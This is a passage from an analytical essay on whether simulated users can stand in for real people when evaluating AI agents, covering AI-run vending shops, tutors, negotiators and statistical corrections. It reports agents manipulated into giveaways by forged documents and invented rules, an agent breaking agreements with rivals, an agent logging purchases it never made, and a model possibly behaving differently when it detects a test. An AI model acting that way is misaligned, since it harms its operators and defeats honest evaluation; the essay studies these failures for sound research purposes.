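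Vaccaro and Curhan also cite evidence that satisfaction with one deal can turn into pride that makes people negotiate the next one worse. MIT Sloan describes two experiments on this problem by Curhan and William Becker, which concern people who negotiate with one partner after another, as purchasing managers do. A customer returning to the same company is in a different situation. In all of these studies, people bargained with people, and the results may not carry over to AI agents, to which people make less generous offers from the start.

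### Customers after the chat

For customer service, the obvious later outcomes are whether customers have to contact the company again and whether they keep buying. In a hypothetical case, agent A closes 70 of 100 requests and 5 of those customers come back with the same problem, while agent B closes 80 and 20 come back. Agent B scores higher at the end of the chat, but agent A has settled 65 requests for good and agent B only 60. An automatic check of the database would catch some of B's failures, such as an exchange the agent never entered, but it would miss a customer who got the right refund and calls again because the agent didn't say when it would arrive.

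Studies that replaced the simulator with people could not measure later effects, because those people were role-playing customers. It is therefore unknown whether real customers whose chats would score 1 on τ-bench contact support again less often than those whose chats would score 0. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study often disagreed with the automatic score, and only data on later behaviour could show whether their opinions or the score predicts it better.

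Companies can collect this evidence, since they can assign callers to agents at random and keep records of later calls and purchases. The practical obstacle is time. Athey and colleagues quote a 2019 discussion among people who run experiments at technology companies, who said that most tests last two weeks or less, although the companies want to know the long-term effect. As with the Tennessee pupils, companies also have to track everyone they assigned, because counting only the customers who call again would leave out those who were satisfied and those who left for a competitor.

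A surrogate index built on past customers may not solve the problem either. The job-training programme ended, and its later effects could plausibly have come from the participants' early employment. A service agent stays in use, so it keeps affecting customers after the company has measured the surrogates. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) proposes a method for such treatments that uses repeated measurements of the surrogates.

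### Ratings after the consequences are known

Developers who train agents on people's ratings can also ask for the rating later, as Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). They observe that a rating given right after a conversation depends partly on the person's prediction of how things will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction.

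Suppose a shopper asks whether a television can play 3D films, and the assistant doesn't know. The shopper rates the assistant higher if it says yes than if it admits that it doesn't know, so training on these ratings teaches it to say yes. If the shopper instead gives the rating after trying to play a 3D film and finding that the television can't, saying yes earns the lower rating.

Waiting for real consequences would make training very slow, so Liang and colleagues simulate them. After the conversation, a language model generates what the user does next and what results, and the evaluator sees this before giving a rating. That rating is the reward in ordinary training. In a study with human users, assistants trained this way helped people reach their goals more often and left them more satisfied than assistants trained on immediate ratings did. All the hindsight in training was simulated,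 so the training gain carried over from simulation to people.

Liang and colleagues also argue from theory that hindsight helps even when the AI's own world model predicts the consequences. The feedback is then only as good as those predictions. They are easy to get right for a television, which either has the feature or doesn't. For a lesson, the simulator would have to predict what a student who copied four answers will remember in a week. A language model playing the student with the whole chat in its input would still have those answers available, so it would probably report that the lesson had gone well.

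## Live deployments: people who learn to work the agent

Most of the human tests described so far gave each person one short session with the agent and a task to finish. Customers of a live agent can come back the next day, try a new argument when the last one failed, and tell their colleagues which one worked. A simulator whose replies follow a fixed pattern does none of this, so an agent may score well with it and then do worse with real customers as they learn how the agent responds.

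Much of the evidence comes from case reports, in which a company or a journalist describes what happened at one site. These reports can show that a behaviour occurs. If one shop agent gives away its stock after a long argument, we know that customers can win such arguments and that a benchmark where nobody argues misses this behaviour. But we can't tell from case reports how often it happens, because they describe memorable conversations and seldom count the dull ones, and because the customers in the best-known cases were AI researchers and journalists, many of whom were trying to make the agent misbehave.

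### A simulated shop and a real one

The most useful cases are small shops, because one company, Andon Labs, built a simulated shop and then helped run real ones. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives a language model $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The model finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. Its score is its net worth after 2,000 messages, including cash and the wholesale value of unsold stock.

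GPT-4o writes the suppliers' emails, but the customers are a formula. For each product, GPT-4o picks a usual price, the daily sales at that price, and an elasticity, which determines how fast sales fall as the price rises. Leaving out the adjustments for weather, season, day of the week and range of stock, the rule amounts to

sales = base sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − usual price) / usual price).

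Suppose a drink usually costs $2 and sells 8 cans a day, with an elasticity of −1.5. At $2.50, 25 percent above the usual price, it sells 8 × (1 − 0.375) = 5 cans. These customers can buy or not buy, but they can't ask for a discount.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original test, finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Claude's worst run ended at $476. Every model had runs that failed, usually because the model misread its situation. In one, Claude believed a delivery had arrived before it had, couldn't stock the machine, decided to close the business, and tried to contact the FBI when it kept being charged a $2 fee.

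In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put a later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Part of the setup was still staged, since Andon Labs played the wholesaler and the agent's emails reached no one else. But the customers were real employees, who wrote to the agent on Slack, a workplace chat service.

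Anthropic reports that employees talked the agent into giving them numerous discount codes and then into lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee's light-hearted request for a cube had set off a run of orders for metal objects. The agent quoted prices without checking its costs, and its net worth fell most steeply when it bought a large number of cubes to sell at a loss. When an employee questioned the staff discount, since nearly all the customers were staff, the agent announced that it would drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

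Persuasion doesn't account for all the losses. The agent turned down $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, and it sold cola for $3 beside a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for harmful instructions, but it was vulnerable to requests for ordinary favours. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant them. Simulated customers built on similar models are unusually polite and agreeable, so a simulation that pairs them with such an agent may never reveal this weakness, because the customers don't push hard.

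### Happy Hour

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and about $14,000 in total sales. On most days, at every site, several people tried to trick the agent. No agent made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs' staff stepped in regularly.

In one episode, an agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet offered everything for $1 and sold $50 of store credit for $1. One customer asked for 1,000 of these credits, and when the agent got the sum wrong in the shop's favour, he asked it to calculate again. It agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000, and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. By the agent's own estimate, the promotion committed it to about $493,000 of costs against $40 of revenue. After someone questioned its finances, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and then cancelled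 the orders, so little of this became a real loss.

A customer had earlier persuaded this agent to include a trust score and a business score in every message. Andon Labs thought the agent gave far more weight to raising these scores than to profit. The customer had in effect replaced the shop's outcome measure with one that customers could influence by being friendly. No simulator described so far lets the counterpart change the outcome measure.

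Some customers reminded the agent that it was supposed to make money, and Andon Labs found that these reminders helped keep it focused on that goal. A simulator in which every customer tries to cheat the agent would therefore also be wrong. Andon Labs acknowledges that offices full of people who enjoy fooling AI systems are less realistic than ordinary workplaces, but it chose them because people there find faults quickly.

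### What Anthropic changed, and whether it held

*Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase in Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic switched the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It gave the agent a customer database, a display of what each item had cost, a web browser, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. It also told the agent to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. A second agent, Seymour Cash, became chief executive and could approve or refuse concessions.

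Weekly losses became rare. Anthropic gives much of the credit to the checking procedure and little to Cash, the chief executive agent. After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the whole price instead of part of it. It refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many, or nearly nine in ten. A developer who used the number of discounts as an outcome reward would have recorded a large improvement and missed the increase in refunds and store credits. Both agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks they shared its blind spots.

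The customers had changed as well. Employees had started to tire of asking for discounts, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. One proposed a contract to fix the price of onions months ahead, which both agents welcomed until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for his choice of name for the chief executive, and the agent announced that a member of staff had been elected to the job. Fewer requests for discounts would have raised profits even if the agent had remained just as easy to persuade. No second shop kept the old agent, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the new one.

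To find customers who weren't bored yet, Anthropic then set up a machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*. Joanna Stern's article about it, also published in To Vima, covers three weeks in late 2025. The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and followed the rules while only a handful of people were in the chat. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One reporter spent hours and more than 140 messages persuading the agent to declare a free-for-all, which was meant to last a day. A colleague cited a company rule that didn't exist, and the agent cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

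The second version had the newer model and the chief executive, and for a while it refused price cuts and special orders. The new safeguard depended on the chief executive's authority, so the reporter who had won the first argument set out to undermine it. She returned with forged documents that appeared to show the company's board had suspended the chief executive's powers and all profit-making. The chief executive discussed the documents with the shop agent and accepted them, and everything was free again.

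Anthropic and Andon Labs suggest that the agent may have lost track of its instructions as messages filled its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once. Anthropic also said that the model had fewer guardrails than the ones it sells, so the newsroom result may overstate the risk for ordinary products. Short simulated conversations would miss a failure that takes 140 messages to appear. In the conversations Suh and colleagues used to train their assistant, the simulated user wrote at most five messages.

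In 2026 a newer agent resisted a similar trick. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Vendo, an agent that bought supplies for a conference while about 25 *Fortune* journalists tried to break it. Vendo refused requests for firearms and marijuana, and it rejected a forged letter on hotel paper that named senior staff. The comparison with the newsroom is loose, because Vendo wasn't running a shop with prices to cut and the journalists had less than three weeks to work out a better forgery.

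Vendo failed in another way. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and bought everything in a rush the night before the conference. Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, admitted that a hundred simultaneous requests were too much for it. He also said that after six months the vending machine in Anthropic's office had done so well that it "started to become a bit boring", but he was describing his own company's product and gave no profit figures.

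Even an agent that nobody exploits can fall short of its simulated results if few people want what it sells. Andon Labs also has a café in Stockholm managed by an AI agent called Mona. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. In Vending-Bench, GPT-4o's guess at base sales guarantees a reasonable number of buyers if the agent stocks the machine and prices sensibly, whereas a real café has to attract its customers.

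### How one discovery spreads

Suppose each customer has a 1 percent chance of finding an argument that makes the agent give something away. A simulator that runs 1,000 separate conversations will record about 10 such losses. Now suppose the customers share a chat channel, everyone uses the argument once it has worked, and the operator never repairs the agent. The first success comes after about 100 conversations on average, and about 900 of the 1,000 end in a loss. The agent and each customer's chance of finding the argument unaided are the same in both cases.

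The assumption that everyone copies the trick is extreme. Many people would keep paying for their crisps, and a company would fix an agent that was losing money so fast. The loss then depends largely on how quickly the operator notices. But the newsroom customers didn't need to copy each other, because when one of them got the prices cut to zero, they were zero for everyone. τ-bench restores its database before each conversation, so one customer's success never affects the next.

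### Students who press for the answer

Students were exploiting teaching software long before language models arrived. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) observed classes using a maths tutoring program. They used the term "gaming the system" for getting right answers and moving on by exploiting regularities in the program's feedback and help. A student might guess repeatedly until the program accepted an answer, or click quickly through the hints until the last one gave the solution.

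Students' later test scores were as strongly related to how often they gamed the program as to their prior knowledge, and much less strongly related to any other off-task behaviour. Frequent gamers scored substantially lower than students who never gamed, even after the researchers adjusted for prior knowledge. The study was observational, so part of the link may arise because students who expect to fail both game more and learn less. The researchers thought that a sense of helplessness, or a focus on finishing, explained gaming better than lack of interest did.

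In a later study, *Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2006), Baker and colleagues had the program respond to gaming with extra exercises on the material the student had skipped, while an animated character looked displeased. Students gamed less, and those who received many of the extra exercises learned considerably more than gaming students usually did.

A chatbot makes gaming easier because a student can ask it for the answer. Such requests were the most common messages to the unrestricted chatbot in the Turkish school experiment. That experiment is stronger evidence that easy answers reduce learning than Baker's observations are, because it assigned the kind of chatbot at random. But it was not designed to show whether students get better over time at extracting answers from a restricted tutor. A study of that question would follow the same students for many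 sessions with an unchanged tutor and check whether the requests that worked became more common.

Developers are already preparing tutors for such pressure. Adak and colleagues list CoDAE, a 2026 method that adds examples to a tutor's training dialogues to address manipulative requests and the tutor's tendency to comply too readily. Another study uses reinforcement learning to train a tutor to withhold answers. Adak and colleagues caution that a tutor keeping to a limit on help is not evidence that the student benefits.

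Simulated students rarely apply this pressure unless a developer writes it into their instructions. The one used to train TutorRL had no homework to finish and nothing to gain from skipping the work, so the tutor had little practice with students who ask for the answer a third time. Always refusing would also be wrong, because a student who demands the answer may be completely stuck. A useful simulator would include both students who want to avoid the work and students who need to be shown the answer, and the two would have to respond differently to the same refusal.

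### Bargaining with a machine, more than once

People bargain differently with a machine, sometimes to its advantage. In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey, Rilling and colleagues (2003) had participants accept or refuse proposed splits of $10, with a refusal leaving both sides with nothing. Participants refused unfair offers of $1 or $2 more often when they believed a person had made them than when they believed a computer had. By contrast, in the group bargaining experiment described earlier, people made lower opening offers to an opponent labelled AI. People may therefore accept harder demands from an openly artificial negotiator but also make it worse offers. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who makes the offers, and a simulator built from negotiations between people would reproduce neither.

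Experience with a machine doesn't necessarily stop people from treating it differently from a person. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The partner was a person or a program, and the researchers sometimes lied about which. The program was better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but it lost this advantage when they knew it was a program. Participants didn't overcome their bias against it even as it kept cooperating. They also didn't learn to exploit it, but this program adapted to its partner's play, unlike a deployed negotiator with frozen parameters.

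Vaccaro and Curhan recommend AI agents for negotiation research partly because the agents are so consistent. After a hostile negotiation, an agent starts the next one with the same personality. This helps in an experiment, where every counterpart should face the same opponent, but it is a risk for a company because a counterpart who finds a tactic that works can use it again in the next negotiation. Vaccaro and Curhan leave open how repeated encounters affect outcomes, including whether a dominant agent's early gains shrink as counterparts grow resentful. They also suggest testing agents that change their manner partway through, which would be harder for a counterpart to learn.

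The human tests of trained negotiation agents provide little evidence on whether people learn to exploit an agent. Chawla and colleagues' participants bargained only once, and Sunder and colleagues' met each agent for three rounds, which is little time to discover an opponent's habits and use them. A better test would have the same people meet one frozen agent perhaps twenty times, while a comparison group meets a different agent each time. If only the first group's scores rose, people would be learning that agent's weaknesses and not just getting better at the game.

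### Amateurs against a Go program

Evidence of this kind from negotiation is thin, and the clearest example of people learning to beat a fixed agent comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a program that learned mainly by playing against itself, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The second program won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into a particular kind of blunder, though it did not play Go well. People could understand and use the method, and Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, beat a top program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

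KataGo's millions of games against itself hadn't corrected the mistake, presumably because copies of KataGo seldom set that trap. A negotiator trained with a frozen copy of itself has a similar problem. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) tested three defences against the attack. Some stopped the known method, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Similarly, the newsroom's second agent resisted the old requests but fell for a new one.

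The parallel with Go is limited. A program found the Go weakness by playing very many games, and people then learned it from the program. The journalists needed only hours of conversation, but their opponent was an agent far from superhuman at running a shop.

### Simulators with hostile counterparts

Some simulators now include difficult counterparts. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a successor to the simulated shop that runs for a simulated year, with adversarial suppliers and delivery problems based partly on Andon Labs' real deployments. In a related competition, several agents each run a machine on the same street. Vending Times reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a 2026 round with the highest average balance, $11,182, after breaking 11 agreements with its competitors. GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. These agents learn about one another over time, but they are rival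 shopkeepers, and the balance measures success against other language models.

*AutoVend* (2026) lists other benchmarks that simulate online stores, a supermarket and a group of up to four shops that share a warehouse. The paper argues that tests which end after one dialogue or transaction miss how a seller's decisions affect later stock and cash. Likewise, a concession may look harmless in one chat and become costly when the customer returns and expects it again.

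The *MIMESIS* simulator is deliberately awkward, and some simulated customers in τ-bench have instructions to keep insisting on a refund. This makes single conversations harder, but the simulated customers don't learn from one conversation to the next. They don't remember that the agent gave in last week, and they can't tell other customers about it. A closer imitation would let them keep notes between conversations, share them, and earn a reward for what they get out of the agent. Dann and colleagues' method for finding simulator errors would help little here, because people's responses keep changing.

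Even then the agent might behave differently with real customers. In PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Petersson argues that simulated safety tests fail to capture how AI behaves under real economic and social pressure. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), he also justified moving to real shops on the grounds that a model may detect that it is in a simulation and act differently because nobody can suffer the consequences. An agent might therefore be firm with a simulated swindler because it has detected the test.

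## Combining many simulated conversations with a few human ones

A developer who can collect only a few hundred conversations with people can use them to correct a simulator's results. The simulator does every task, people do a random sample of the same tasks, and the difference between their results on the shared tasks shows how far off the simulator is.

### Subtracting the simulator's error

Suppose an agent succeeds in 75 percent of 10,000 simulated conversations, each on a different task. People then do 400 of these tasks with the same agent. On those 400, the agent succeeds 74 percent of the time with the simulator and 63 percent with people. The simulator is 11 points too generous there, so the developer subtracts 11 points from the large simulated average:

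corrected estimate = 0.75 − (0.74 − 0.63) = 0.64.

This is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for any situation with many machine predictions and few real measurements. They call the subtracted term the rectifier. The standard error of the corrected estimate is

√( Var(f − Y) / n + Var(f) / N ),

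where f is 1 if the simulated conversation succeeds and 0 if it fails, Y is the same for the human conversation, n is 400 and N is 10,000.

The second term is tiny here, so the standard error depends almost entirely on how often f and Y differ on the same task. If they agree on 70 percent of tasks, the variance of f − Y is 0.30 − 0.11², or about 0.288, and the standard error is 0.027. The 400 human conversations alone have a standard error of √(0.63 × 0.37 / 400), or 0.024, so the 10,000 simulated conversations the developer paid for have made the estimate less certain. If simulator and person agree on 85 percent of tasks, the standard error falls to 0.019. The simulated conversations reduce the standard error only when agreement exceeds about 76 percent. That is a demanding standard, although two sets of results with these success rates would agree on 56 percent of tasks by chance.

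The subtraction removes the simulator's average error, so that error does no harm. But a simulator with exactly the human success rate is useless for this purpose if the agent succeeds with it on different tasks than it does with people. A low calibration error doesn't rule that out, because it is computed from averages over groups of tasks.

### Giving the simulator less weight

A developer can avoid the loss at 70 percent agreement by trusting the simulator less. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight λ:

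estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average on all other tasks − simulated average on the shared tasks).

With λ = 1 this is the simple correction, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulator. The best weight for an average is

λ = Cov(Y, f) / ( (1 + n/N) × Var(f) ),

which the developer estimates from the shared tasks. In large samples the weighted estimate is never less precise than the human data alone. In the example, λ is about 0.34 at 70 percent agreement and 0.72 at 85 percent.

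| | Standard error, simple correction | Standard error, weighted | Human conversations that would be as precise as the weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 people alone | 0.024 | 0.024 | 400 |
| With simulator, 70% agreement | 0.027 | 0.023 | about 445 |
| With simulator, 85% agreement | 0.019 | 0.018 | about 720 |

The last column is the effective sample size, which Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) derive in *The Mixed Subjects Design* for experiments that combine human participants with language-model predictions. Their design treats human responses as the gold standard and predictions as extra observations that may or may not be informative. They also provide a power analysis for deciding how many of each to pay for.

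The gains so far have been small. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of roughly 0.35 between the predicted and human decisions, close to the 70 percent row of the table. The paper also cites a study of two large surveys in which the gain was at most 14 percent.

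Whether such gains are worth buying depends on the relative cost of simulated and human conversations. Dou and colleagues put the cost of their simulated evaluation at under 3 percent of the cost of the human one. At 3 percent, simulating all 10,000 tasks costs as much as 300 human conversations. At 85 percent agreement, the simulated conversations are worth about 320 human ones, so the developer barely breaks even. Simulating 2,400 tasks costs as much as 72 human conversations and, at that agreement, is worth about 250. At 70 percent agreement, recruiting more people would be cheaper in both cases. Hullman and colleagues also caution that researchers who have collected enough human data to measure the simulator's error may be able to answer their question with that data alone.

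### Why one conversation is hard to predict

Even a perfect simulator would often disagree with people on individual tasks, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent and the simulator reproduced each one exactly, one simulated and one human conversation on the same task would still agree only two thirds of the time. The simple correction would then be worse than using the human conversations alone.

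The perfect simulator does help if the developer averages many simulated runs of each task, which removes the simulator's share of this randomness. Under the same assumption, 400 people plus the simulator can give an estimate at most as precise as 600 people alone would, however many tasks the developer simulates. The remaining uncertainty comes from chance variation in how each human conversation goes, which no simulator can predict. The limit is higher if the agent nearly always succeeds on some tasks and nearly always fails on others.

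Simulation also adds nothing if people have already done every task in a fixed benchmark. The simulated average on the tasks people did then equals the simulated average on all tasks, so the two cancel and leave the human average. Zhou and colleagues' participants covered all 165 tasks in τ-bench, so a correction could not have made their estimate of the agent's success rate on those tasks more precise.

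*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested the paired design with a real robot arm that picked up and placed objects, using 60 paired real and simulated trials and many more in simulation alone. For each real starting position, the researchers averaged the results from 20 slightly different simulated ones. For one control program, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25 percent. The large-sample formula would predict a reduction of nearly half, but the researchers did not use the weight λ, and they chose more cautious intervals that hold for small samples.

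For a second control program, simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.59 over four starting positions, and the method saved over 20 percent of the trials. When the researchers left out one position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. That position was hard both in simulation and in reality, so the simulator had apparently predicted little beyond its difficulty. A customer-service benchmark with a few nearly impossible tasks could make a simulator look predictive in the same way. Once a better agent solved those tasks, the correlation would disappear, and the developer would need more human conversations than before to get the same precision.

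### Which people the correction represents

The 400 people have to come from the population the score is meant to describe, and even then the correction is right only on average. Seshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded 50.0 percent of the time with the simulator, 50.6 percent with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Correcting to the overall human rate of 45.2 percent cuts the error for the second group from 10.6 points to 5.8 but raises it for the first from 0.6 points to 5.4. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a survey in which correcting the overall average reduced the bias for non-Hispanic white respondents by 44.7 percent and increased it for women by 58.5 percent. Correcting each group separately would solve this, but each group would need its own human sample,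 and splitting the 400 people into four equal groups would double the standard error within each.

People who drop out cause a different problem. If older customers are less likely to finish the conversation, the developer can give more weight to those who do. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* combines such reweighting with simulated ratings of AI output. Tigre and Souto tested a similar method, which needs a list of everyone the researchers invited and a record of who responded. Its estimates stayed close to the truth if the researchers had correctly modelled either who responds or what people would answer. But when the decision to respond depended on the answer itself, its 95 percent intervals almost never contained the true value. This could well happen in customer service, since customers whose problems aren't being solved are probably the most likely to leave.

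### Corrections and further training

Hullman and colleagues use the term heuristic validation for finding that a simulator is close to people and then relying on it alone. They consider this suitable for exploring ideas but too weak for confirming them. Even small errors can seriously distort a comparison if they are related to what is being compared. In one example they cite, a model's labels were 90 percent accurate, but when an analysis used them in place of human labels, its 95 percent intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time. Likewise, if a simulator scores an old agent 3 points too low and an equally good new one 3 points too high, its errors average to zero, but the results show a 6-point gain that doesn't exist.

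A correction carries over to new cases if the error depends mostly on the simulator and little on the case. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found such errors when six language models predicted how people in 12 countries would answer 60 survey questions. Measuring the models' average error on each question in seven countries and subtracting it in the other five reduced the error there from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. By analogy, a correction measured on several agents might work for another agent that treats customers similarly.

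A correction measured on one agent doesn't carry over to an agent trained with the simulator, because training steers the agent toward whatever the simulator overrates. In the invented negotiation, the simulator overstated the score of the agent that demanded 6 points by only 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 from the trained agent's simulated 8.1 gives 7.8, but people would have given it 4.5. Suh and colleagues found a similar problem with real people. Training produced a 20-point gain with their prompted simulator, but people hardly preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one. A fixed correction would have left the simulated gain unchanged.

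A fixed correction also has no effect on training. The training rule uses only the difference between each reward and the average reward, and subtracting 0.11 from every reward lowers the average by 0.11 too. To change what the agent learns, the correction has to vary with what the agent does. Hullman and colleagues describe a method that estimates the simulator's error separately for each kind of input. In the negotiation, it would subtract 0.3 points when the agent demands 6 and 3.6 points when it demands 9. The corrected rewards would be 5.4 and 4.5, so training would favor the lower demand, as it would with people.

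The early agent rarely demands 9, which makes the acceptance rate for that demand hard to estimate. If 5 percent of 400 human conversations contain it, the developer has 20 of them, and the estimated rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. That error changes the score by about one point, slightly more than the 0.9-point difference the developer needs to detect. The developer can show people more of the rare demands and then weight the results by the known chance of selecting each one. Even so, the agent will later try things that nobody thought to test, so the developer has to collect human data again as training proceeds.

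### Checking with people during training

A fresh human sample can be small if the aim is to catch a training gain that is mostly false. Suppose the agent succeeds with people 63 percent of the time before training, and training raises its success rate with the simulator by 20 points. Fewer than 100 human conversations with each version give an 80 percent chance of detecting that gain if it holds for people. Confirming a gain of 5 points takes about 1,400 with each version. A sensible plan would be to run small checks at intervals, to catch the kind of failure Suh and colleagues found, and save the large sample for the version the company means to release.

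Between human checks, developers can score the agent against simulators it doesn't train with and stop training when those scores begin to fall. Suh and colleagues recommend such tests as a practical proxy for people, though they stopped their own training when the reward had levelled off. That reward measures only how well the agent does by the standard it trained on. In LOGIGEN, a developer who tracked scores with GPT-4.1 as the customer and stopped when they began to fall would have stopped before the agent's sharp decline.

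Held-out simulators can miss errors that all of them share. In Zerhoudi's survey study, 58 percent of the variation in the models' errors was common to all six, so agreement among them was weak evidence that they were right. A held-out simulator is also no longer an independent test once the developer has used it to decide when to stop, and the same is true of human samples. If ten versions of an agent all succeed with people 63 percent of the time, and the developer tests each on 400 people, the highest-scoring one will typically score about 67 percent, so the published figure should come from a new sample.

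Predictions can help without the risk of bias when the developer compares the old and new agents directly. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka propose using model predictions as extra measurements in randomized experiments on people. A company could randomly assign customers to the two agents, use a simulator to predict beforehand how difficult each customer's request will be, and adjust the results for those predictions. Because assignment is random, prediction errors are about the same on average in both groups, so bad predictions would waste money but wouldn't favor either agent.

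### Recommendations and their costs

The 2026 studies mostly agree that simulation is best for narrowing down the options and that the final comparison should be made with real people. Screening in simulation is cheap, but it can show differences that real people don't. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychology and management studies in which language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. A developer who compares two versions of an agent in simulation may therefore find a clear winner where customers would notice no difference. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes screening for a customer-service agent already in use, where the same five automatic evaluators scored simulated and production conversations. The simulated conversations were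 substantially longer than the real ones, which is a reason to keep checking versions against production data after screening.

Zhou and colleagues advise developers to use different human conversations to improve a simulator and to test it, as prediction-powered inference also requires. For this reason, they trained no simulator on their own 451 participants' conversations. Separating the conversations leaves fewer for testing. If the developer in the worked example uses half of the 400 human conversations to tune the simulator, the weighted standard error at 85 percent agreement rises from 0.018 to 0.025, slightly higher than with 400 people and no simulator. To make up for this, tuning would have to raise the correlation between simulated and human results from 0.68 to about 0.86. Tuning makes more sense if the developer will use the improved simulator many times.

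*ARGUS* (2026) recommends counting only the conversations in which the simulated customer followed its instructions. With the simulators it compared, the customer broke its instructions in 48 to 61 percent of the agent's successful conversations, for instance by giving away key information early or by compromising whenever the agent struggled. With ARGUS's own simulator, this still happened in about a third of successful conversations. The paper warns that training on task success alone could teach agents to exploit these lapses. Filtering requires checking every conversation and discards many that the developer has paid for. It may also distort comparisons, because a weak agent that struggles more often will probably lose more of its conversations to the filter than a strong one.

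Zerhoudi suggests running several simulators and giving people the cases on which the simulators disagree most. In the survey study, this worked better for differences between two countries than for a single country's answers, because errors common to both countries cancel. With six simulators, sending people the 20 percent of comparisons with the most disagreement reduced the share of wrong estimates among the rest from 63.7 to 54.8 percent, counting only comparisons with enough data to judge. The method is useful for deciding which cases to give people first, but it can't show that the remaining estimates are reliable.

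Tigre and Souto's advice is the most expensive to follow. They hold that a check of a simulator applies only to one type of question, model version, prompt, population and period, so a company that updates its simulator's underlying model has to test it with people again. They also want developers to be prepared to abandon the simulator when the human data are too poor to correct it. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the GPT-5.2 agent with Gemini-3.1-Pro, the ranking of simulators by resemblance to people stayed largely the same, so a company that changes its agent may not have to choose a simulator again. But a correction also requires the error in the success rate to stay the same, and their result doesn't show that it does.

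For negotiation research, Vaccaro and Curhan propose using many AI-to-AI negotiations to estimate how warmth and dominance affect results, and smaller samples of people to find where those estimates are wrong. The human samples are still expensive because they have to cover the combinations of traits where people and models differ, and nobody knows those combinations in advance.

Companies with agents already in use can get human outcomes more cheaply from their own customers. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) tests simulators on 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking platform, 793 of which led to a verified payment. Nearly all the conversations come with a profile of the parent, so a simulator can play a similar customer and researchers can compare its decision with the parent's. The study also examines whether the simulator's errors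 make particular sales tactics look more rewarding than they are, which a developer would need to know before training on the simulator. These records cover only the tactics the deployed agent used, so a company would still have to try new tactics on some real customers.
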